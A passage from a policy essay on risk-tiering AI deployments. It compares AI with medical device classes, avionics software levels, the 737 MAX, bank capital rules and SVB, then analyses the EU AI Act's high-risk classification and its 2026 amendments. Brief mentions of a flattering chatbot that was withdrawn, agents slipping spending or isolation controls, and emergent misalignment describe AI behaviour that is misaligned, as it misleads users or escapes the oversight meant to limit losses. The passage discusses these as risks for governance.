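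Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve m times as fast, where

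0.5 + 0.5m = 2

so m = 3. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × computing power for experiments)

In the model, discovering methods three times as fast with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra assumes that methods are discovered two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labor. She raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This agreement is weak support for her estimate, since people judge their own speed poorly and other plausible weights in the model would give a very different answer.

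Faster research can bring medical and scientific benefits sooner, but it can also bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to test each model. If an AI makes a mistake in training code, the error may affect every product that uses the resulting model, whereas a mistake in a shop's website affects one shop. Yet the shop and the AI company could use the same coding agent, with similar permissions and the same label.

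The change is also gradual, so even people watching for it may notice it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A company can't determine when its coding agents have become riskier just from the share of code they write, because they could write most of it while people still make all the important decisions. To classify those agents, the company would need to track how fast its models improve and how much of the work still depends on people.

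### Free tools and a ban on superintelligence

Some people would deal with these dangers by encouraging narrow tools and forbidding superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement also says that AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity, so it does not call for a halt to AI in general.

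Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the institute, proposes a way to distinguish the two in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. Systems that lack any of the three can still be extremely useful. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't do legal research, and a program that predicts protein shapes excels at that one task but takes no actions. Aguirre would allow tools like these, with safeguards that depend on their risk.

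Like the proposal, this position is optimistic about optimizing limited tools hard, but it restricts systems mainly according to their capability. Engineers could optimize a compiler tuner as hard as they like. A specialized grid dispatcher would also fall outside the ban, so society would still need separate safeguards against blackouts.

The extremes are easy to tell apart, but general-purpose models are harder to classify. A model that answers single questions can become an autonomous agent when a developer connects it to a web browser and runs it in a loop. A company may sell a general model as a narrow tool because its customers use it for only one task. Narrow ability can be dangerous too, as the attack on HAWK showed. Coding tools are especially difficult because a policy that promotes them as harmless may speed up development of the superintelligence it is meant to prevent.

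A blurred boundary can still be useful. Legislators set speed limits even though no exact speed separates safe from dangerous driving, and a ban could likewise start well below the point where experts expect disaster. Its supporters would have to accept losing some valuable systems. They would also need a measure that companies can't easily game, such as the limits on computing power that Aguirre proposes.

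Even OpenAI, a leading developer, now argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it made that argument with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in November 2026, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The signatories of the 2025 statement want no superintelligence built for now, whereas OpenAI's wording leaves room for it below some limit.

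### What to check before assigning a tier

A company can sort its own systems better without settling that dispute. It can look at what each system has permission to do, which networks it can use, how much money it can spend and how long it can run unattended, because these can differ greatly between two systems with the same task.

| What to check | Restricted compiler tuner | General coding agent tuning the same compiler |
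|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Choose standard transformations | Edit any file on the build server |
| Network access | None | The internet and internal systems |
| Money | None | The company's cloud account |
| Running time | 500 attempts | Until an engineer stops it |

The restricted tuner belongs in a light tier, but the coding agent doesn't, at least until the company reduces its access. Administrators can find most of these answers in each system's settings.

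A cap on the total an agent can pay out is safer than a cap on each payment, because it doesn't become looser as the agent speeds up. Suppose a support agent can issue refunds of up to €100 each, handles ten a minute, and works unattended for eight hours overnight. It could pay out €480,000 before anyone arrived in the morning. If a new model worked twice as fast, the same permissions would allow €960,000. A limit of €2,000 on the night's total would cap the loss from refunds at that amount with either model.

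These limits work only if the agent can't get around them. The company should keep the spending limit in a payment system that the agent can't change and retest the isolation with each new model, since controls that worked on one model may fail on a more capable one. It should also reassess the agent whenever someone gives it a new tool or wider access.

A full review of every new model would be expensive when developers release them every few weeks. But a company can save its tests, run them automatically on each version, and have people review the agent only if the results get worse or its access changes. Until a new version passes, the company can keep using the old one if the developer still offers it.

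## What medical devices, aircraft and banks show about sorting by risk

Regulators have sorted medical devices, aircraft software and banks by risk for decades, and they have good records of what happened in the tiers with lighter rules. Risk tiers for AI are too new to have such records. In all three industries, sorting has spared most products and firms a great deal of work. Its failures have usually come from a wrong first rating, a rating that no longer fit, firms deliberately staying just below a threshold, or "safe" assets that lost value together.

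### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The maker of a class III device normally has to show in a clinical trial that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most class II devices take a lighter route called 510(k), in which the maker only has to show, often through laboratory tests, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

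*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, describes 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 over faults that could kill or seriously harm patients. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through 510(k), the lighter route, and in another 8 it had been exempt from review. Critics blame the lighter route for most of the serious recalls, but a very large tier will produce most of the recalls even if each device in it is fairly safe.

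Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) therefore counted all devices, not only the recalled ones, in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*. They took every device that came through 510(k) or the full review meant for class III between 2008 and 2017, and followed it until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
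| Recalled over the most serious kind of fault | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

About 93% of the seriously recalled devices came through the lighter route, but so did 99% of all devices. Allowing for time on the market, a fully reviewed device was 7.3 times as likely to have a serious recall as one from the lighter route. A faulty pacemaker is more dangerous than a faulty wheelchair, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of high-risk devices, which can reveal faults. The higher recall rate therefore doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices worse. The figures suggest that the FDA mostly put the riskier devices in the higher tier, but we can't tell from them how many recalls full review prevents, because the two routes handle different devices.

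Fully reviewing every device would have been very expensive, because the FDA would have had to do about 90 times as many full reviews. If the extra reviews had prevented half of the serious recalls in the lighter tier, there would have been 108 fewer recalls, or one fewer for every 262 extra reviews. Most of those reviews would have required a clinical trial.

Moving only the higher-risk devices in the tier up to full review would prevent far more serious recalls per review than moving the whole tier. Of the 1,196 anesthesia devices that came through 510(k), 41 had a serious recall, compared with 6 of 5,375 orthopedic devices. On the same assumption, full review would prevent one serious recall for every 58 anesthesia devices reviewed, but only one for about every 1,800 orthopedic devices. Nobody had these figures in 2008, but the FDA can use them now.

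The system also let many class III devices skip full review. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 of them through the lighter route, more than the roughly 169 it approved from new applications for full review. Congress had allowed this for older types of device until the FDA wrote rules for them, which took decades. Of the 80 serious recalls of 510(k) devices described above, 13 involved class III devices.

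Metal-on-metal hip implants were among the devices that used this gap. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's claim to equivalence back through more than five decades of earlier devices, some of which surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

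When each new device is compared only with the one before it, every comparison can look reasonable even though the last device differs greatly from the first. For example, if each device puts 5% more stress on some part than its predecessor did, the twentieth successor puts about 2.7 times (1.05²⁰) the original stress on that part.

Fully reviewed devices can drift in the same way. Manufacturers change them through supplements to the original approval, and these supplements often rest on weak clinical data or none. Dubin and colleagues cite estimates of the median number of supplements per device that range from 6.5 to 50. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached patients through a supplement. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because it tended to fracture.

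### AI in medical devices

Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the United States have reached the market through 510(k) clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 such devices (6.3%), some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

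Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. A later study weakens the case this makes for requiring trials. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of the gap disappeared after they adjusted for other features. For a typical device combining software and hardware, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

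Whether a device included hardware made more difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Ren and colleagues also found that people had reportedly used many of the recalled devices in ways the maker had not expected. A trial before release may not reveal such uses, because trials usually have trained staff and clear instructions.

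The FDA leaves some low-risk software out of its tiers. Since a 2016 law, software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle has not counted as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors is also exempt, as long as the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. This exemption works only if doctors actually review those reasons.

Whether a wellness product needs review can depend on how its maker describes it. In July 2025, the FDA warned the company Whoop that a wristband feature estimating blood pressure was an unauthorized medical device. Revised FDA guidance from January 2026 allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure without review if the maker offers them only for wellness and not to diagnose or treat disease. This spares many harmless products an expensive process. But a falsely reassuring reading can lead someone with high blood pressure to skip treatment,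 even if the product is sold only for wellness.

### Software in aircraft

Aviation regulators rate software by the worst effect its failure could have on an aircraft. Based on that rating, the main standard, DO-178C, sets the objectives developers must meet. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a 2013 NASA paper, Holloway counts them as follows. The last column gives the usual number of objectives that someone other than the developer must check.

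| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 63 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

(Other accounts give 62 objectives for level C.) Levels A and B differ mainly in who checks the work. Below level C, developers don't have to write detailed low-level requirements or show that their tests run every statement in the code, but they still have to test the program against its high-level requirements.

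Some duties stay the same from level A to level D. A 2018 analysis of the standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, shows that even level D developers must label every version, record problems and control changes. These practices take little effort and make later investigation possible, so the standard requires them at almost every level and reserves the expensive tests for critical software.

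Holloway wrote that after about two decades under the standard's previous version, investigators had not attributed any fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. This very good record is harder to explain. According to the FAA's analysis, the standard often gives no reason why a particular set of objectives should be enough for its level. The number of objectives at each level reflects long experience with conventional software and can't be used to work out how many checks a language model needs.

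### Sharing a computer safely

An aircraft computer often runs software from several levels at once. Without protection, a faulty maintenance program could overwrite data the flight display relies on, or use so much processor time that the display stops. Developers must either bring all the software up to the highest level or show that the less-tested software can't interfere with the rest. Engineers use the term "partitioning" for isolating software in this way.

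*Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes how engineers decided whether to partition the software for a helicopter's flight displays. The software had components at levels A, B and E. Because few components were below level A, building everything to level A might have been cheaper at first. But it would have made every later change to a minor component expensive, so the engineers chose partitioning.

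Their design gave control of memory to a small central program, which had to meet level A. Lower-level software could not write to memory belonging to a higher level. Higher-level software could read lower-level data only in a controlled way, and its developers had to show that bad data would not make it unsafe. The first memory-protection method the engineers tested slowed the program by up to 50%. Another method reduced the final overhead to about 1% of processor time and 5% of memory.

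Modern aircraft computers commonly run software from levels A to D on one shared module. Lukić et al. (2025) describe this arrangement in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653-Compliant Avionics*.

The aviation rule would be demanding for AI. A company can isolate a compiler tuner from a grid dispatcher if they are separate programs with separate permissions. If both use one general-purpose model, nobody can yet show that training it to tune compilers leaves its grid dispatching unaffected, and the experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt that it does. Under the rule, the company would have to use separate models or hold the compiler training to the same standard as the grid training.

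### The Boeing 737 MAX

Holloway notes that the whole argument for a level's safety depends on choosing the right level. The wider safety analysis that engineers do for each function of an aircraft also depends on this choice, which was made incorrectly for the 737 MAX.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

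Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it with familiar controls. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots in both accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's simulator tests of the activation had left out the sensor failure, which set off several other alarms at the same time on the real flights. The FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions without clear instructions on how to account for multiple alarms.

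The rating mattered because aviation rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The lower rating allowed Boeing to have MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, although the plane already carried two. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* criticized this design. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

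Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had first designed the function for high speeds, but during flight testing it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail had to move further. The limit on each movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could act again after the pilots had corrected it. A panel of international regulators concluded that Boeing had not adequately evaluated the worst case after these changes, as Bellamy (2019) reports. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also found that Boeing had not kept the documents it gave the FAA up to date.

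The FAA had several chances to notice MCAS. Boeing mentioned it in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasize it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The US transportation department's inspector general concluded that Boeing later failed to report the extent of the changes to MCAS and their possible effect on safety, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

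The FAA then estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. It let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash came about three months later.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more checks of the code against those requirements would probably not have prevented the crashes. The crashes are therefore not a reason to require level A software for every function. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the formal process and still ended up with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

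Rating MCAS's risk again after the low-speed change would have taken much less work than applying heavier rules to everything. The FAA's review of the fixes (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The eventual fix compares both sensors and normally limits MCAS to one activation each time the nose rises too high. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion.

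### Bank assets that looked safe

Bank regulators sort assets by risk so that banks hold more of their owners' money, called capital, against the riskier ones. Under the international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, a bank needed

capital ≥ 8% × Σ (risk weight × amount held)

added up over all its assets. The table shows the result for some typical assets.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
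|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8.00 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 |
| Top-rated mortgage bond (US rule from 2002) | 20% | $1.60 |
| Government bond of a rich country | 0% | $0 |

The weights made ordinary lending cheaper to fund. A bank with $50 billion in company loans, $30 billion in mortgages and $20 billion in government bonds needed $5.2 billion in capital, compared with $8 billion under a flat 8% rule. A flat rule also gives banks a reason to choose risky loans, which pay higher interest but require no more capital than safe ones.

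But the weights gave banks a reason to turn mortgages into bonds. A bank that sold $100 of mortgages and bought $100 of top-rated bonds backed by similar mortgages could cut its required capital from $4 to $1.60. The rating agencies had assumed that mortgages in different places would not default together. When house prices fell across the country, they did, and errors that were supposed to average out added up, as the correlation formula given earlier predicts. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

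Even small losses could do damage. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Ospina and Uhlig estimate that top-rated mortgage bonds lost only 2.3% on average through 2013. That would be a mild loss on a company loan, with $8 of capital behind each $100, but it is enough to use up all of the $1.60 required behind each $100 of these bonds. Market prices fell much further during the panic, so banks that had to sell lost more.

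Heavier rules on every asset might have helped, if they were simple. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England looked at about 100 large banks before the crisis. The ratio of capital to total assets predicted bank failures better than the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. International rules have since added a minimum of 3% of total exposure, but kept the risk weights. For the top-rated bond in the table, that roughly doubles the minimum capital, from $1.60 to $3. A low uniform minimum limits the damage from a wrong rating, while the weights still discourage the riskiest loans.

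### Silicon Valley Bank

The United States sorts banks as well as their assets. After 2008, Congress set stricter rules for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, it raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks above $100 billion. The Fed gave many of them lighter rules. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later.

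SVB put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds. These had low risk weights because the borrower was very unlikely to default. But the weights took no account of interest rates, and when rates rise, existing bonds lose value by roughly

percentage loss ≈ duration × rise in interest rates

where duration is, loosely, the average time until the bond pays out. With a duration of six years, a rise of three percentage points costs about 18%. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as all the bank's capital. SVB did not have to count those losses.

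On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it. The regulatory tiers had treated a bank of this size as less dangerous to the financial system, but the government declared its failure a systemic risk and protected all of its depositors. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and First Republic failed less than two months later. All three relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, so their depositors had the same reason to run.

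In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also said that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not made it fix the problems they found. Its chapter on supervision reports 54 formal findings against the bank from 2019 on. A stricter tier does little good if supervisors don't enforce their warnings.

The lighter tier mattered too. According to the review, under the older and stricter liquidity rule SVB would have been about 9% short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short two months later. This would have been a useful warning, but no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose most of its deposits in two days. The stress tests of the time might not have helped, since their scenarios for a severe recession assumed low interest rates. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA,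 supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that heavier requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Some critics think even this blames the 2018 changes too much. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* points instead to inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. Rising rates were the immediate cause of the losses, but they affected every US bank and most survived, so they don't explain why this bank was so badly prepared.

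Applying the strictest rules to all 4,000-plus US banks would be hard to justify, because the authorities can usually close a small bank over a weekend with little wider damage. A stricter rule for the middle tier is easier to defend. Suppose it covered 15 banks and cost each an illustrative $50 million a year, or $750 million in total. The deposit insurer first estimated that SVB's failure would cost it about $20 billion, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such failure every 27 years.

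SVB's growth also shows how a risk tier can lag behind a bank's size. The Fed moved a bank up a tier when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. SVB's average passed that threshold in early 2021, when the bank already had about $140 billion. The Fed then gave it time to adjust, and its first stress test under the new tier would have come in 2024, a year after it failed.

### Staying just below the line

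Averaging over four quarters is meant to stop a bank from escaping a tier by shrinking for a day. Banks have strong reasons to try. In the United States, a bank with $10 billion in assets becomes subject to a cap on debit card fees, which at first cut the average fee from about 44 cents to about 22. If its customers make 100 million card payments a year, reaching that threshold costs the bank $22 million a year. A bank that earns 1% on its assets would need another $2.2 billion in assets to make up the loss.

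Some banks limit their growth to avoid stricter rules. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao found an unusually large number of banks just below the size thresholds that Congress set after the financial crisis. They used the size of the cluster to estimate what the rules cost, since a bank will give up more growth to avoid a more expensive rule. The cost was substantial, but significantly lower than banks reported. Regulators who rely on companies' own estimates may therefore make the tier with lighter rules too large.

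The same thing happens outside finance. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that many French companies stop growing at 49 employees because many labor rules begin at 50.

A threshold is a proxy for danger, and companies optimize against it. Staying small to avoid a rule doesn't always defeat the rule's purpose, because a bank that remains at $9.9 billion is smaller and its failure would do less harm. The problem is greater when a firm can change its rating while keeping the risk, as banks did by swapping mortgages for mortgage bonds.

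A company can also avoid stricter review by how it describes a product. The House committee describes a plan at Boeing to play down MCAS. Employees worried in 2013 that if they presented it as a new function, regulators might require more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. An honest but brief description may have the same effect, so regulators need to ask what a function can do as well as what the company calls it.

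Phasing rules in gradually reduces the incentive to stay below a threshold. If the $22 million loss built up evenly between $10 billion and $20 billion in assets, each additional $1 billion would cost the bank $2.2 million and earn it $10 million, so it would have no reason to stop growing. Rules that sort AI models by the computing power used to train them could cause models to cluster below a sharp threshold in the same way.

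### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each of these failures has a plausible equivalent in the deployments considered here.

| Failure | In older industries | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first rating | Boeing assumed pilots would quickly correct MCAS | A utility assumes operators will catch a dispatcher's errors |
| Drift | MCAS gained authority; SVB tripled in size | A support agent gains the power to issue larger refunds |
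| Crowding | Banks stop just short of $10 billion | A developer splits one system into several smaller ones |
| Correlated losses | Top-rated mortgage bonds fell together | Thousands of advertisers use one flawed model |

The comparison is weakest on timing. Ren and colleagues found that the median recall of an AI-enabled device came 458 days after authorization. AI companies now replace their leading models every few weeks or months. By the time a comparable record existed for one model, few people would still be using it. Regulators would instead have to learn from records of similar uses across many models, which is harder when each new model behaves differently.

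Older products also have narrower abilities. A tongue depressor can't do a pacemaker's job, however it is used. A device's class therefore limits what it can do, while a label on an AI product does so only if the developer restricts the product's access.

The aviation standard fits language models especially badly. For level C and above, developers must trace code back to detailed requirements. They can't do this for a language model's weights, which nobody wrote to meet particular requirements. A company can test the model's outputs against general requirements, which is close to what the standard requires at level D, where the worst expected effect is minor. For a grid dispatcher, the company would need other evidence, such as the automatic checks on dispatch plans described earlier.

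Regulators also know less about AI failures than about failures of aircraft or medical devices. Investigators can recover an aircraft's flight recorder, and device makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, although Dubin and colleagues warn that these reports can be inaccurate and incomplete. Most users of an AI system have no comparable duty to report a failure, and a bad answer may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

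AI systems are easier to withdraw than medical devices or aircraft, though. Surgeons had to operate again to replace a failed hip, and the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, but OpenAI restored an earlier version of its flattering chatbot in about a day. A company that can withdraw a system so quickly can tolerate more mistakes in its first ratings, provided that it notices them and the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

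## AI laws that sort systems by use

Lawmakers have had to sort AI systems without the long records that regulators of older industries can use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed attempt so far. It sorts systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do.

### How the AI Act sorts a system

A company first checks whether its system does something the law bans outright. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. The newest ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

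A permitted system can still be high-risk under Article 6 in either of two ways. The first applies to an AI system that is a product already covered by EU safety laws, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. The system is high-risk if an outside body must assess that product.

The other way is through a list in Annex III of the law, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Being used in one of these areas isn't enough to make a system high-risk. For example, the list includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that books their interview rooms.

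Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their use is on the list. The provider, which is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can claim the exemption if the system only does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improves work that a person has finished, such as by pointing out contradictions in a written decision
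- detects departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the person's judgment
- prepares for an assessment, such as by finding the relevant law for an official who decides on benefits

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because the labels may influence the decision. Once a system meets one of the conditions, though, nobody has to assess separately whether it is dangerous, and the Commission accepts that some risks might remain.

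A system on the list loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that only looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Profiling customers to choose their adverts doesn't make an online shop's system high-risk, because that use isn't on the list.

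The law requires transparency for some systems. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output so that software can recognize it. The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026).

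The Act leaves all other systems nearly unregulated. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever tier their systems are in, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

### What high-risk status requires

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration among the duties for high-risk systems. A provider must identify and test for risks, check its training data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. After release, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

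These duties are mostly checks on the system and its results. They do not directly limit optimization pressure, so a provider can train a high-risk system as hard as it likes if the result meets the requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own compliance.

The provider decides which tier its system belongs in, and national authorities can challenge the decision. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with 50 employees and a turnover of €5 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €150,000, while compliance would cost it €216,000 or more in the first year, by the estimate cited earlier.

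The fine alone would therefore not make compliance worthwhile, even if the company were certain to be caught. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may worry a startup far more. In 2026, the EU extended the lower limit on fines to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. For one with a turnover of €100 million, this cut the maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million.

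### When the purpose changes

A system's legal purpose is the one its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Customers may use the system for something else. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one.

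If a shop buys a chatbot to answer customers and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system. DLA Piper (2026) explains that this can happen to users of general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, because the user determines the specific use.

The original provider can still be responsible. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider advertises the system for them.

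When a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give the new provider technical documents, access for testing, and information about known failures. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, an original provider that clearly forbids the change is also exempt from this duty. The shop would then have to document a system it didn't build, possibly without the original provider's help. It would probably do better to buy a specialized hiring tool, which may be what lawmakers wanted.

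### The four deployments under the law

| Deployment | Usual treatment | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | Nearly unregulated | Becoming a safety component of a regulated product |
| Adverts | AI-written text needs a machine-readable mark | Targeting job adverts or trying to influence votes |
| Support agent | Customers must know they are dealing with AI | Judging a person's creditworthiness, or reading emotions from a caller's voice |
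| Grid dispatch | Depends on whether it is a "safety component" | A failure that would endanger health and safety |

The support agent's legal tier doesn't depend on how much money it can pay out. The agent that could refund €480,000 overnight is in the same tier as one that can't issue refunds. An agent with no access to money would be high-risk if it listened for anger in customers' voices. The law sorts systems this way because it protects fundamental rights as well as safety, but a company can't use an agent's tier to estimate how much money the agent could lose.

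Advertising is mostly outside the high-risk tier. Even classifying people by age or gender for advertising is not a high-risk biometric use, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The law treats election messages more strictly than sales pitches or social media posts, the same gap that El and Zou found in OpenAI's limits on training.

### How the line moved in 2026

The high-risk duties were to start applying in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause. Many member states were worried too, because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply weren't ready. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published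 one of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The Commission proposed amending the law in November 2025. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026. Duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for those on the Annex III list, and on August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

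Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The provider can keep selling new copies of the unchanged system. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. Because developers release new language models often, the number of systems that stay exempt will depend heavily on whether replacing the model inside a product counts as a significant change.

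Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still list their systems in an EU database. Cooley reports that the Commission proposed ending this requirement, but the Parliament and the member states refused. They shortened the form instead, so a provider no longer has to summarize its reasons for claiming the exemption or name the countries where it sells the system. It must still write down its full assessment before release, and authorities can ask to see it.

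The requirement is easy to meet and makes under-classification easier to find. Outsiders couldn't tell which New York employers had decided that the hiring law didn't apply to them, but the EU database will at least show which companies have claimed this exemption. Without the companies' reasons, though, a journalist or a rival will find it harder to spot a bad claim.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI from the definition of a safety component if it is "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of tasks such as performance optimization, efficiency and automation. But Article 6(1b) includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

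The exception is important for grid dispatch because a provider could otherwise present a dispatcher as software that only cuts costs. If a faulty schedule could black out hospitals, Article 6(1b) should still make the dispatcher a safety component. The classification in this case therefore depends on what would happen if the system failed, as it does in aviation regulation, rather than on the provider's description.

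### The draft guidelines on classification

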